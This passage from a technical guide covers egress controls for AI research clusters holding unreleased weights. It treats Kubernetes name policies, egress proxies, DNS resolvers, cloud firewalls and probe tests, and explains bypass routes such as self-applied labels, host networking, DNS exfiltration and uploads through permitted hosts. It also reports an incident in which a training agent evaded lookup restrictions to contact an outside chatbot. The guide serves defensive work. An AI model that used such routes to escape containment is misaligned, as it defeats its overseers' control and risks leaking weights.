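1. The operator writes a policy with two parts. One part lets the pod query the cluster's resolver and sends those queries through Cilium's DNS proxy, a component on each machine that handles only name lookups. The other part permits the name `licence.example.com`.
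2. The pod asks for the address of that name, and the DNS proxy forwards the query to the resolver.
3. The resolver returns one or more addresses and a lifetime, for example 300 seconds, after which the pod should ask again.
4. The DNS proxy records the name, the addresses and the lifetime. Because the name matches the rule, Cilium adds the addresses to those the pod may contact.
5. The pod connects, and the filter on the machine finds the destination address among the permitted ones.
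6. When the lifetime ends, Cilium removes the address unless a connection is still using it. A new connection needs a new lookup.

From the fifth step on, the name is no longer used. Cilium generates an ordinary address rule, and its documentation warns that name rules share all the limitations of address rules. Cilium does keep the list of addresses up to date, so the operator doesn't have to.

Cilium's tutorial, *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, demonstrates the effect with a pod that may contact `api.github.com`. Its request to `support.github.com` times out after five seconds, but would have succeeded if the two names had resolved to the same address. Because blocked requests time out, researchers tend to report them as a slow network, and a log of blocked connections saves support staff a lot of time.

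Cilium tracks DNS lookups for each pod but combines them across the machine when it decides which addresses to permit, so one pod's lookup can add an address to another pod's rule. This hardly matters for a rule with an exact name, since the address does belong to that name. But a rule whose pattern is a bare `*` permits every address that Cilium has recorded on that machine, including those from other jobs' lookups.

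By default, Cilium keeps at most 50 addresses per name for each pod and discards the oldest unused ones. If a site changes its addresses every few seconds, Cilium can discard one that a program still has cached, and the program's next connection to it fails. Lookups through the DNS proxy also depend on the Cilium agent running on the pod's machine. Microsoft, which offers Cilium-based filtering on its cloud, added a separate component that keeps lookups working if the agent stops.

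Lookups can also fail if the operator restricts which names pods may look up. Cilium answers a forbidden query with a "refused" code, and container images based on Alpine Linux, a small Linux distribution, may then stop searching before trying forms of the name that the policy permits. Cilium can be set to reply "no such name" instead, which these images handle correctly.

### Calico, Google and the Kubernetes project

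An older method doesn't use the DNS proxy. The open-source project *FQDNNetworkPolicies* (FQDN means fully qualified domain name, the full name of a host) runs a program in the cluster that looks up each listed name at intervals and writes the addresses into standard policies. This works with any plugin that enforces standard policies. But if a site gives different addresses to different callers, the program may write one address into the policy while the job receives another, and the job's connection then fails. The project now advises users to move to Google's official feature, which has a confusingly similar name.

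FQDN network policies are a feature of Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google's hosted Kubernetes. According to Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*, they require GKE's newer network layer, Dataplane V2, and accept addresses only from the cluster's own resolver. Pods can still look up any name, so the resolver needs its own restrictions. If a program keeps an address after its DNS record expires, GKE refuses the next connection but lets a download already under way continue.

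Some earlier GKE versions ignored a name policy entirely if its ports section contained `protocol: ALL`, a bug Google has since fixed. Google Cloud's *GKE networking known issues* lists another bug, in versions 1.29 to 1.33, where deleting a name policy could briefly crash the agent that enforces the rules. This is a problem for anyone who prunes entries regularly and a reason to run version 1.34 or later.

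Calico is the other widely used plugin. Tigera, which develops it, sells two extended editions, and support for domain names in rules is one of the paid features. Tigera's *Egress access controls* states that the open-source edition doesn't support them. A comparison table that the Kubernetes project compiled in September 2023 lists Calico as supporting domain names without separating the editions, so a reader who relied on it could choose the open-source edition expecting that feature.

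The open-source edition has features that standard policies lack. Its policies can deny traffic as well as permit it, follow a set order, and apply to the whole cluster. A logging action lets an operator see what a rule would match before enforcing it. Tigera's sample default-deny rule covers every namespace except three that hold system services. On a cluster with only standard policies, each new namespace is unrestricted until somebody adds a policy to it.

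Kubernetes' *NPEP-133*, a design proposal with the status "Implementable", would add domain names to cluster network policies, a newer kind of rule that administrators set above the level of namespaces. The domain-name field is still experimental and would work only in rules that permit traffic. The proposal's reasoning is that a plugin never knows all the addresses behind a name. An incomplete list makes some legitimate traffic fail under a permit rule, but it lets forbidden traffic through under a deny rule.

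| Software | Names in rules | What `*.example.com` covers | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Kubernetes policy | No | Not applicable | Ranges written by hand |
| Cilium | Yes | One level of subdomain; `**.` covers all levels | 50 per name and pod by default |
| GKE with Dataplane V2 | Yes | One level | 50 per policy |
| Calico, open-source edition | No | Not applicable | Ranges written by hand |
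| Calico, paid editions | Yes | Wildcards supported | Learned from lookups |
| Kubernetes proposal | In permissions only | All levels | At least 100 per name |

The wildcard column matters to anyone who changes systems. On GKE, `*.example.com` permits `api.example.com` but not `eu.api.example.com`. The Kubernetes proposal would permit both, so an operator who copied the GKE rule across unchanged would widen the allowlist.

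### Two sites behind one address

None of these systems can tell two sites apart when they share an address. The Kubernetes proposal lists this problem as out of scope. Google Cloud gives an example from its own services, whose interfaces all share one range of addresses. A rule that permits `compute.googleapis.com`, the service for managing rented machines, also lets the pod reach Google's other cloud interfaces, including file storage, which accepts uploads.

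How much a name rule allows beyond the named site depends on the destination. A rule for a university server with its own address allows little else. A site behind a large content delivery network shares its addresses with unrelated sites, and the operator can't find out which ones at any given time. Before approving a name rule, a reviewer should take a minute to look up who owns the addresses behind it. If the owner is a content delivery network or a large cloud provider, the rule covers more than the named site.

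A component that reads the requested name, such as an egress proxy, can distinguish between sites that share an address, which an address filter can't do, although the component has limits of its own. Name rules are therefore a poor substitute for a proxy in a cluster that holds unreleased weights. They work better as a limit on the proxy. If the proxy's pods may connect only to the addresses of approved names, an attacker who takes over the proxy can't reach an arbitrary server, but can still reach every site that shares those addresses.

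### The claim that OpenAI uses Cilium

Cisco, the networking company, claims in a blog post that OpenAI chose Isovalent to secure its infrastructure. Cisco bought Isovalent, the company behind Cilium, in 2024, so the claim comes from the seller. The post points to a case study, *OpenAI Uses Isovalent for a Common Networking Foundation*, but it quotes nobody from OpenAI and doesn't specify whether the product runs on research clusters or on the machines that serve customers.

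OpenAI's August 2026 post and the passage on network policies in its 2024 description both describe network isolation without naming a plugin, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim. It is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the vendor.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Cilium, published a more detailed case study in September 2026 on another AI company, Preferred Networks, which standardised five production clusters on Cilium. CNCF has an interest in showing adoption, but the study gives the number of clusters and what replaced the old arrangement.

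Confirmation about OpenAI would reveal little about its allowlist anyway. Cisco argues in its post that Cilium's rules follow a workload's identity and no longer depend on addresses. This is true for traffic between pods, which have labels. Servers outside the cluster have no labels, so Cilium's rules for traffic to the internet still depend on addresses.

### Who can change the rules

A default-deny policy protects a cluster only if the people and programs it restricts can't change or add network policies. Network policies are additive, so anyone who can create one in a namespace can allow all traffic there without touching the default-deny policy. Kubernetes' built-in `edit` role, which many teams give to their members, includes that right. A laboratory should give researchers a narrower role that lets them submit jobs and read network policies but not write them.

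A less obvious way around the rules is to add a label to a pod. For example, a policy might let pods labelled `needs-licence: "true"` contact the licence server. Researchers write their own job files, including the labels, so anyone who can submit a job can get this access by adding one line. A program running inside a job can also create a pod with that label if the job has credentials for creating pods.

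Admission checks can stop a job from giving itself labels that open network access. Kubernetes runs these checks on each request to create or change an object before storing it, and a check can refuse the request or alter it. For these labels, a check can compare the label with the identity of whoever submitted the job and refuse a mismatch. It can instead delete any such labels in the job's file and attach the right ones itself, which leaves less to get wrong. It must also cover label changes to running pods, because a pod that gains a label can gain the permissions that go with it.

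OpenAI reported in 2024 that admission policies on its research clusters set a baseline for what containers may do and for their network access, though it gave no detail about labels. Tigera suggests checking labels in the pipeline that deploys software. A pipeline check helps catch mistakes, but a user who submits a job directly to the cluster bypasses it, so the cluster also has to check labels at admission.

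Rules that select namespaces depend on namespace labels, which some users may be able to edit. The example uses `kubernetes.io/metadata.name` because Kubernetes attaches that label itself and nobody can change it. The `egress` namespace needs particular care because anyone who can start a pod there with the label `app: egress-proxy` gets the same outside access as the proxy. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters* recommends running egress gateways in a dedicated namespace that network administrators control.

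Rules set above the namespace level give stronger protection because a namespace's own policies can't override them. In Cilium, deny rules override allow rules, and a cluster-wide policy can apply a deny rule to every research pod. An operator could block every pod except the proxy and the resolver from reaching anything outside the cluster, so a stray allow rule in some namespace would have no effect. Storage outside the cluster would need an exemption by address range. The Kubernetes proposal offers similar control through a tier of rules for administrators.

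### Pods that use the machine's own network

A job's file can enable host networking, which makes the pod use the machine's network connection and address instead of its own. Kubernetes doesn't define how network policies affect such pods. In the most common implementation, the network plugin can't distinguish their traffic from the machine's, so it ignores these pods when matching policies to pods. A default-deny policy that selects every pod in the namespace then doesn't restrict them.

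An admission check should refuse host networking for research jobs. Kubernetes includes such a check as part of its "baseline" security level, and an operator can switch it on for each namespace. This is harder to enforce on research clusters than on most others, because some distributed training setups use host networking to get faster links between machines.

Attaching each pod to several networks is another way to get fast links, but Google Cloud's *Set up multi-network network policies* lists name-based and cluster-wide policies as unsupported in that arrangement. An operator who needs either option for speed should assume that Kubernetes rules alone won't contain those jobs.

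### A cloud firewall as the second layer

A firewall outside the cluster covers much of what the plugin misses. Cloud providers let customers attach rules to the rented machines, and the provider's network enforces them regardless of what happens in Kubernetes. These rules apply to pods on host networking, pods that started before their policy took effect, and the machine's own container image downloads.

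Google Cloud describes a layout in which ordinary machines run the jobs and a few gateway machines run only the egress proxy. One firewall rule denies all outgoing traffic from the network, at the lowest priority so that it doesn't override the rules the cluster needs to operate. A higher-priority rule lets the gateway machines connect to outside hosts on ports 80 and 443, the usual web ports. If a job on an ordinary machine escapes every Kubernetes rule, the firewall still blocks it from the internet.

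The layout fails if a job can run on a gateway machine. Operators prevent this with a taint, a mark on the machine that keeps Kubernetes from placing any pod there without a matching "toleration". But the toleration is a line in the job's file, so an admission check has to stop researchers from adding it, as with labels.

The firewall's main weakness is that it applies rules to whole machines rather than individual pods. If two jobs with different permissions share a machine, the firewall has to allow both jobs any access that either one needs. It works best as a coarse rule that blocks all outside access for the machines that hold weights, while the Kubernetes policies handle the differences between jobs.

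The firewall is harder to use against a compromised proxy. In the Google layout, the gateway machines can reach any web server, so the firewall isn't the independent barrier that OpenAI's August 2026 requirement calls for. It becomes one only if the operator also restricts the gateway's destinations, which brings back the address problem.

Google's firewall accepts domain names, but Google Cloud's *FQDN objects overview* lists several restrictions. The firewall keeps at most 32 IPv4 and 32 IPv6 addresses per name, doesn't accept wildcards, and is unreliable for names whose addresses expire in under 90 seconds. It also can't distinguish between sites that share an address. Google advises against using the feature for most of its own domain names.

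An operator can still make this layer useful by keeping the gateway's list of destinations short. If internal mirrors and private links have replaced most outside services, the gateway may need only a dozen. The operator can ask each vendor for fixed addresses and write those into the firewall. The few sites behind content delivery networks can go through a separate gateway that jobs holding unreleased weights can't reach. Cluster administrators should not also be able to change the firewall. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over one administrator's account can remove both layers.

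## The egress proxy and the name resolver

The example policies in the previous section let jobs connect only to the egress proxy and the cluster's resolver. Any data a job sends outside has to go through one of them, so the allowlist is only as strong as the checks made there. The resolver is easy to neglect while securing the proxy, and by default it forwards lookups for almost any domain name.

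### One package download through the proxy

Suppose a build job, which is still allowed to use the public package index, needs a file from `files.pythonhosted.org` to assemble the image for the fine-tuning run. The operator has set the job's `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable to the proxy's address, and pip, the Python installer, reads that variable when it starts.

1. pip connects to the proxy and sends a one-line request, `CONNECT files.pythonhosted.org:443`, for a tunnel to that host and port. The job does not look up the host's address.
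2. The proxy identifies the job. It can go by the pod's network address, but Kubernetes later gives the same address to another pod, so the proxy needs a current record of which pod holds which address. A certificate that the cluster issued to the job is better evidence.
3. The proxy looks for the host on the list for that job. If the host is missing, the proxy refuses the request.
4. The proxy looks up the host's address and checks that it is a public one. Without this check, a job could use the proxy to reach internal services that the network policies keep from it.
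5. The proxy connects to that address and reports to pip that the tunnel is ready. pip then goes through the usual handshake with the package server and checks its certificate, while the proxy copies encrypted bytes in both directions.
6. The proxy logs the job's identity, the host, the decision and the reason for it. When the tunnel closes, it can add the number of bytes that went each way.

Stripe's *Smokescreen*, an open-source proxy that carries most of the payments company's outgoing traffic, works in much this way. By default it identifies a job by the name in the job's certificate, after checking that a certificate authority the operator chose has signed the certificate and not revoked it. Stripe wanted the public-address check because its servers send notifications to web addresses that customers supply, and without the check a customer could have used those notifications to scan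 Stripe's internal network. Some download tools can't present a certificate to a proxy, so an operator can run a small program in the same pod that holds the certificate and forwards their requests.

Smokescreen can also add the operator's own message to each refusal, such as a link to the form for requesting a new allowlist entry, so researchers know at once that the proxy blocked their request.

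### Three depths of inspection

The proxy in the example reads only the host name in the request. A proxy can also read the name in the TLS handshake that follows, or decrypt the traffic.

| What the proxy reads | What it can decide | What it costs | What it breaks | If the handshake hides the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host name in the CONNECT request | Which job may open a tunnel to which host and port | Little; the proxy only copies encrypted bytes | Programs that ignore proxy settings | No effect on the check |
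| Name in the handshake | Whether the session names a listed site | Little; the proxy reads the first message of each connection | Protocols whose first message contains no site name | The proxy sees only a general name belonging to the hosting company |
| Decrypted traffic | Method, path, account and content of each request | Processing time, plus a signing key and many passwords in one place | Tools with their own certificate stores, and programs that accept only one certificate | The program should retry with the name visible, if it supports this |

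The CONNECT check is simple and works with most tools, but it relies on the host name the job supplies and doesn't verify that the session inside the tunnel is for that site. The proxy connects only to the listed host's address, so this matters mainly for hosts that share servers with unrelated sites, such as those behind a content delivery network.

A proxy can narrow that gap by reading the handshake as well. The opening message of an encrypted web connection normally contains the site's name in readable form, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI), so that a server hosting many sites can present the right certificate. Fox (2023), in *Application-Layer Egress Control in Kubernetes*, showed how to set this up in Squid, an open-source proxy. Squid reads the name, passes listed connections through without decrypting them and blocks the rest. The firewall services of the large cloud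 providers can match on the same field, though Fox noted that Google's name-based firewall rules don't.

The team whose address rule failed in April 2026 replaced it with a gateway of this kind. dashecorp's *Envoy SNI egress gateway* (2026) describes about 50 lines of configuration for Envoy, an open-source proxy, running in a single pod. In the team's test, three listed hosts answered normally, while connections to `google.com` and `example.com` failed during the handshake. Changes to Anthropic's addresses no longer mattered, because the gateway matched the name and looked up the address itself. The agents' login credentials also stayed inside the encrypted session. Another product the team had tried ended the session and logged in again on the agent's behalf, which broke the agents' login method.

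Connecting the agents to the gateway took three attempts. The team first set `HTTPS_PROXY`, but every request failed, even to listed hosts, because the gateway expected a handshake and didn't support CONNECT. The team then changed the cluster's resolver to direct listed names to the gateway, but reverted the change because it also diverted the tool that deploys the team's configuration from GitHub. The third version, which stayed in service, gives only selected pods a separate resolver that answers each listed name with the gateway's internal address. The agents need no proxy settings, which helps with programs that ignore them.

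This design keeps the allowlist in two places, the resolver's file and the gateway's. If somebody adds a name only to the resolver, the lookup succeeds but the gateway cuts the connection, which looks like a fault at the other end. The team planned to compare the two files automatically, but generating both from one source would be better. At the time of writing, the team had not restored its default-deny policy, so a program that got an outside address without the resolver could bypass the gateway.

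#### When the handshake hides the name

Newer software can encrypt the site's name too. Fox's slides show the principle under its older name, encrypted SNI, in which the program gets a public key through a name lookup and uses it to encrypt the site's name. In the current form, Encrypted Client Hello, the readable part of the message contains only a general name, usually the hosting company's. If that general name isn't on the allowlist, a gateway that reads the handshake blocks the connection. If the operator adds it, the gateway may let through every site that the company hosts this way.

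Operators can usually avoid the problem by having the resolver withhold the type of DNS record that carries the key. Without the key, a job's tools send the name in readable form. Jobs behind a CONNECT proxy don't need to look up outside names, so they normally never receive the key.

#### What decryption breaks

To decrypt traffic, the proxy acts as the endpoint of the job's encrypted session and opens a second session to the outside server. It generates a certificate for the outside site on the spot, signs it with the laboratory's own certificate authority, and presents it to the job. Every tool in the job has to trust that authority, and research tools look for their lists of trusted authorities in different places.

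Many Python programs use the list of trusted certificate authorities in the certifi package instead of the operating system's. The environment variables `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` and `SSL_CERT_FILE` point most of them to a different file, and recent versions of pip use the system's list. Git has the setting `http.sslCAInfo`, and Node.js reads `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`. Several of these settings replace the tool's list instead of adding to it. If the proxy decrypts only some sites, the file has to contain the public authorities as well as the private one, or connections to the other sites will fail.

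An operator can put all of this in the base container image, but researchers bring their own images and create new Python environments. When a download fails with "certificate verify failed", the top answer in a web search is often to turn off certificate checking. A researcher who does that loses protection on every connection the tool makes. A few programs accept only one particular certificate, so they can't work through a decrypting proxy.

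Decryption also makes the proxy a more valuable target. An attacker who takes it over can read every password and access token that passes through, and one who copies the signing key can impersonate any website to any job. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* describes the precautions taken in a small example, the proxy for the organisation's Hermes agent. The setup program creates the key file with owner-only access, so the key is never on disk under looser default permissions, and the installer verifies the proxy program's hash before unpacking it. On a cluster with many users, it would be safer to keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without revealing the key.

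For most entries, the proxy can compare the name in the CONNECT request with the name in the handshake and refuse the connection if they differ. This gives good protection with little overhead. Decryption is worthwhile for the few hosts where the laboratory has to distinguish downloads from uploads, or its own accounts from other people's. An operator who decrypts all traffic will spend months on certificate errors and store many credentials in one place for little gain.

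### One list for each kind of job

Because the proxy knows which job is calling, it can give each kind of job its own list. Smokescreen keeps the lists in one file, with a section for each identity, which it calls a service. A list for the cluster in this example might look like this:

```yaml
version: v1
services:
  - name: image-build
    project: platform
    action: enforce
    allowed_domains:
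      - pypi.org
      - files.pythonhosted.org
  - name: fine-tuning
    project: research
    action: enforce
    allowed_domains:
      - licence.example.com
  - name: new-benchmark
    project: evaluations
    action: report        # lets everything through and logs a warning
    allowed_domains:
      - data.example.org
default:                  # any identity not named above
  project: other
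  action: enforce         # no domains listed, so it permits nothing
```

The proxy refuses hosts that are not on the list under `enforce`, lets them through but logs a warning under `report`, and permits everything under `open`. The `report` action works like log-only mode for a single type of job instead of a whole cluster, so it suits a new type whose needs nobody knows yet. The operator ends the trial by changing one word in the file. Fly.io, a hosting company, shows the resulting log entries in its guide *Smokescreen*. Each entry records that the proxy allowed the connection because the rule was in report mode, so an operator can count the connections that enforcement would have stopped.

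While a job is set to `report`, it has no working allowlist. A `report` line is easy to mistake for an `enforce` line when skimming the file, and people forget to end trials. Stripe provides an option to disable a named action and gives `open` as the example. An operator could presumably use it to disable `report` as well on the proxy that serves jobs with access to unreleased weights, and run trials on a separate proxy.

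The file can also contain a global allow list and a global deny list. Every identity can reach a host on the global allow list, including identities set to `enforce` whose own lists don't mention it. The global deny list overrides the other rules, except that an identity can still reach a denied host that is on its own list. Convoy, which makes software for sending webhooks, includes this case in the sample file it publishes for its users, with a comment pointing it out. On a research cluster the global allow list should stay empty, so that each section shows everything its jobs can reach.

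An allowlist for each type of job works better than one for each team or researcher, because a cluster usually has fewer than a dozen types. With one list for each team, every job gets the access that any job in the team needs, so a training run with access to weights can reach the sites that a colleague's data-collection script uses. If each researcher has a list, nobody will read them all. The types of job include image builds, package imports, evaluations, fine-tuning of public models and training of unreleased ones, and several of them should have empty lists.

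GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a compromise between central and local control. GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, runs coding agents for its customers. An administrator writes a base list, then chooses whether projects may extend it. If they may not, GitLab ignores any domains a project adds to the list but still enforces the project's own blocks. A research cluster could likewise let each team make its own list stricter without asking anyone.

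All of this depends on the identity being hard to misuse. If researchers could name their job type in the job file, anyone could choose the type with the longest list, just as they could with pod labels. The cluster should instead issue the certificate based on who submitted the job and which namespace it runs in. Squid and similar proxies are not connected to Kubernetes, which Fox counts as a drawback, so the operator has to build this link. The certificate also identifies the whole pod, so a program that a model writes inside that pod may be able to use it. Code written by models should run in a separate pod whose identity has an empty list.

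### Git over SSH, and very large downloads

Some traffic doesn't suit a web proxy. Researchers often fetch code with Git over SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines. A CONNECT proxy can carry SSH because it copies whatever bytes arrive, but SSH's opening message contains no site name, and SSH is harder to decrypt than web traffic. The proxy would therefore have to allow the connection based only on the CONNECT request.

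Git can fetch the same repositories over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, and an `insteadOf` line in its configuration rewrites SSH addresses so researchers don't have to change their scripts. With that line in the base image, the operator can refuse SSH to all outside hosts. The proxy can enforce this by requiring a listed hostname in the HTTPS handshake. Limiting the proxy to port 443 isn't enough, because an SSH server can listen on that port too.

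Some programs prefer HTTP/3, which runs over UDP and bypasses a CONNECT proxy. If the network policies block UDP traffic leaving the cluster, these programs normally fall back to an older version of HTTP. Databases inside the cluster need their own network policy, which is easy to forget. dashecorp left its database port out of its first attempt at default deny and noted the gap for the next one.

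Very large downloads can hold up every other job that needs the proxy. Downloading a public dataset of 50 terabytes, for example, would fill a connection of 10 gigabits a second for about eleven hours. Smokescreen can limit the number of open tunnels separately from the number of incoming requests, which matters because the proxy handles a CONNECT request in moments, while the tunnel it opens may last for hours. Neither limit is on by default, and neither restricts how much data one tunnel carries.

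It is better to download the dataset with a separate import job than to give the training job a direct rule to the dataset's addresses. Operators may be tempted to add such a rule under deadline pressure, but it bypasses the proxy's list and log, and in practice it stays in place after the download. The import job runs on machines that hold no weights, with its own proxy and a list containing only the dataset's host. Like the fetcher in a split package mirror, it leaves the checked files in shared storage for the training jobs. The operator deletes the list when the import is complete.

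An import area is the only reasonable option for some datasets. Some large image collections consist of links to pictures on a very large number of unrelated websites, too many for an allowlist to cover. The machines that download the pictures need nearly open web access, so their only connection to the research cluster should be the storage where they leave the finished files.

### Why the resolver is also a way out

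When a job looks up an unfamiliar outside name, the cluster's resolver sends queries outside the cluster until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner learns which name the job looked up and chooses the answer the job receives. A job can therefore exchange small amounts of data with an outside party even if the cluster blocks every other connection. Network rules on pods don't stop this, because the queries leave from the resolver, which is allowed to connect to outside servers.

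The channel is slower than a web upload. Sending a whole set of weights this way would take a very long time and a conspicuous number of lookups, but a password or an access token is only a few dozen characters. Salmon (2026), in *ChatGPT flaw let hackers steal data via DNS queries*, reported that researchers had found a gap of this kind, since fixed, in the environment where ChatGPT runs code.

Closing it takes three changes, and they work best together.

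The resolver for research pods should resolve only the names of the cluster's own services and the laboratory's mirrors, and return "no such name" for anything else without forwarding the query. In the many Kubernetes clusters that use CoreDNS, this mostly means removing the line that forwards unknown names. Jobs behind a CONNECT proxy are unaffected, because they pass the host name to the proxy without looking it up. In dashecorp's design, jobs do look names up, but the resolver returns the gateway's own address for listed names, so no query has to leave the cluster. However, the team kept the cluster's ordinary resolver as a backup for its agents. Unless the backup also refuses outside names, the agents can still send queries out through it.

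The proxy should look up outside names for the jobs, and only after checking them against the allowlist. Otherwise, refused requests would still produce outgoing queries. Wildcard entries weaken this check. With `*.example.com` on the list, a job can make the proxy look up any name under that domain, and the domain's owner sees each one. That is harmless if the owner is a trusted supplier, but it is another reason to prefer exact names.

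The proxy's resolver should accept only names on the allowlist and only a few record types. DNS records can contain addresses, free text, mail settings or keys for encrypting the TLS handshake, but opening a web connection requires only an address, so the resolver can refuse nearly every other type. Some services inside the cluster also use a type that gives their port number, which the operator can permit for internal names. Limiting the types reduces how much data an answer can bring in, but a query for an address still reaches the owner of the name and can carry data out.

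Other resolvers need the same attention. The example policies keep pods from querying outside resolvers directly, but public resolvers also accept queries over HTTPS, so the proxy's list should not include any of their host names. Cloud providers also run a resolver for each rented network, and the usual firewall rules may not apply to it. Amazon's security groups, for example, don't filter queries to it. Amazon sells a separate DNS firewall, which Fox includes in his survey.

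OpenAI had to close such a gap in September 2026, when an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got past the restrictions on name lookups and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company added blocking controls at two independent layers and said that either one would have prevented the access. It also restricted lookups in that environment to a short list of domains and record types, began deploying more detection for DNS traffic, and brought forward its model-assisted testing of the network controls.

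The fix follows the same lines as the three changes above, and all of them were standard advice long before 2026. The incident is evidence of how such a gap can persist. The web proxy in that environment was working and had refused the agent's direct request to the chatbot, so someone who tested only the web route would have found it closed. OpenAI had hardened its research clusters only weeks earlier, and its safety case rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

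### Probes that should fail

The way to check such an assumption is to try to break it from inside an ordinary job. The probe has to use the same kind of image, labels, identity and machines as a researcher's job. An administrator's pod often has wider access, so its results don't carry over. A small job that runs every hour on each group of machines, and again after every change to the rules, could make these attempts:

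| Attempt from inside the job | Right result | Likely cause of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Connect to an outside address without the proxy | Times out | Network policy or firewall rule is missing |
| Request an unlisted host from the proxy | Refusal | Proxy is in report mode, or the host is on a global list |
| Request a host that only another job type may use | Refusal | Proxy has confused the identities |
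| Request an internal address from the proxy | Refusal | Proxy doesn't check for public addresses |
| Look up an outside name | "No such name" | Resolver still forwards unknown names |
| Send a query straight to an outside resolver | Times out | Network policy permits DNS to any address |
| Download a small file from a listed host | Success | Network or proxy is down |

The download in the last row is needed because all the forbidden connections also fail on a machine with no working network, so that machine would pass a test that checked only for failures. dashecorp tested both allowed and forbidden hosts for its gateway. If the machines have IPv6 addresses, the operator should also run the attempts over IPv6, because people often write rules for IPv4 alone.

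The probes should try to contact an outside server and domain that belong to the laboratory, so that a successful probe does no harm and the laboratory can see what arrives. Checking for arrivals is important for name lookups, because a query can reach the outside server even if the answer never gets back. The probe would then report a failure although data had left the cluster. The server should raise an alert if it receives anything from the cluster, whatever the probe reported.

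Missing results should also raise an alert. On a dashboard that shows only successes, a probe that crashed a month ago looks the same as a closed network.

Scheduled probes can't protect a job that starts between two runs, but Kubernetes can run a short check in the pod before the main program begins. The check tries a forbidden connection and stops the job from starting if the connection succeeds. This also catches a pod that starts before its network policy takes effect. The admission step should add the check to each job, since a researcher could otherwise leave it out.

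### When the enforcement is missing

A control fails closed if jobs stop when it is absent, and fails open if they continue. GitLab's sandbox for coding agents fails open unless the customer changes a setting. It relies on Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, which must be installed in the job's container image and needs certain operating-system permissions. If the program is missing or can't create the sandbox, the agent runs anyway. GitLab writes a warning to the job's log, but none of the customer's network rules apply, so the agent can reach anything the machine can reach.

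GitLab explains this as a way to keep flows running, which is a defensible choice for a company that mainly wants its software built on time. But a customer could easily miss it, because GitLab's *security considerations* states that by default flows can reach only the GitLab server, which is true only while the sandbox is running. An administrator who reads that page and then lets a team use its own container image may have no network restrictions, and the only sign would be a log line that few people would read when the job succeeds.

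An administrator can require the sandbox by ticking "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". A job without the sandbox then stops with an error, and individual projects can't turn the requirement off. GitLab warns that this still can't guarantee isolation for every project. The check looks for a command with the right name inside the job, and a project that supplies its own image or setup script controls what that command does. GitLab therefore advises customers to also restrict outgoing traffic where the jobs run, with a firewall on the machine or a Kubernetes network policy.

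Research clusters should control a job's network access from outside its container. A check inside the container can catch an honest mistake, but the job may be able to change it. With default deny in the network layer, a missing proxy setting or a crashed proxy leaves the job with no connection, and the researcher reports the problem within minutes. LatchGate's *Egress Proxy*, from a small project that controls what software agents may do, takes the same approach. If the proxy is unreachable, the system reports its status as degraded, and tasks that need the proxy fail.

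Smokescreen's allowlist file is optional, so an operator should start a test copy without the file and see what it permits. If it permits everything, the deployment needs a check that stops the proxy from starting when the file is missing. Jobs can't do much without the proxy and the resolver, so a cluster needs at least two copies of each. Otherwise, people will press for a temporary direct route during the first outage.

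Stopping a job after an alert needs its own test. Business Standard reports that in the September incident, OpenAI's training run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. An operator can rehearse this by deliberately opening a forbidden route in a test namespace that contains nothing valuable. The rehearsal should measure the time from the probe's first success until the job stops, and how much of that time people spent deciding who was allowed to stop it.

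## Permitted destinations that also accept uploads

A cluster can pass every one of those probes and still leak data, because the probes check that forbidden connections fail, and data can also leave through permitted ones. An allowlist entry for a shared service specifies a host, but the risk depends on which customer's account receives the data.

Suppose the operator permits `github.com` so that the fine-tuning job can download its training library. A tampered package in the same job could include an access token for a stranger's account and use it to upload a file to that stranger's repository. The upload would go to the same host as the download, so the proxy's log would show one more visit to GitHub. GitHub is therefore an upload-capable destination, meaning a permitted host to which a job can also send data, possibly to an account the laboratory doesn't own. Most of the outside services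 that researchers request are upload-capable.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests questions to ask about each domain. Can a stranger get their own address under it and watch what arrives there? Does the service accept data sent with a stranger's key, or let a stranger control a place that receives submissions? Is the domain's owner trustworthy? PromptArmor sells security for AI tools and wrote the guide for people whose coding agents might follow instructions hidden in a web page. The questions apply equally well to a dishonest employee or a tampered package.

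If the answers are bad and the job still needs the service, the operator has to narrow its allowlist entry. Most ways of doing so need a proxy that decrypts the traffic to that host.

### Code hosts, and why a download-only rule breaks Git

Researchers install much of their software straight from repositories, often at a specific version. An allowlist entry for all of `github.com` also lets a job create repositories, push code and post in public discussions.

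The simplest way to narrow the entry is by request method. Every web request starts with a method. GET asks for content, HEAD asks for a description of it, and POST and PUT usually send something. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the cloud version of its Codex coding agent, describes a setting that lets customers limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which blocks the methods that normally send or change data.

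This rule stops ordinary Git downloads. Git's own protocol specification describes a download like this:

1. The program sends a GET request for the repository's `info/refs` page, with the parameter `service=git-upload-pack`. The server returns a list of branches and the latest commit on each.
2. The program sends a POST request to a path ending in `git-upload-pack`. The request lists the commits it wants and some that it already has.
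3. The server returns the missing data in one compressed pack.

A push starts with the same GET request, but with `service=git-receive-pack`, and then sends the new files in a POST to `git-receive-pack`. The names describe what the server does, so `git-upload-pack` handles downloads. An operator who blocks it to prevent uploads will block downloads instead and still allow pushes.

Git fetches and pushes both use POST, so the rule has to check the path. The proxy can permit POST only to paths ending in `git-upload-pack` and refuse any request with `git-receive-pack` in its URL. It can also require the path to start with a particular owner and repository, such as `/example-org/training-library`. The allowlist entry then specifies the account as well as the host, which solves most of the problem for public code.

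Limiting the size of the POST also helps. Each line of a download request names one commit and takes 50 bytes, so a one-megabyte limit allows about 20,000 lines but is far too small for a model file.

Path rules can't separate uploads from downloads in Git LFS, an extension for storing large files, because it requests both through the same path. The proxy must read the body of the request or block the extension. Path rules also don't apply to SSH, which the operator should already refuse. A job that needs only one fixed version of a repository can avoid the Git protocol, because GitHub offers each version as an archive that a plain GET request can download.

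#### Limiting GitHub to the laboratory's own accounts

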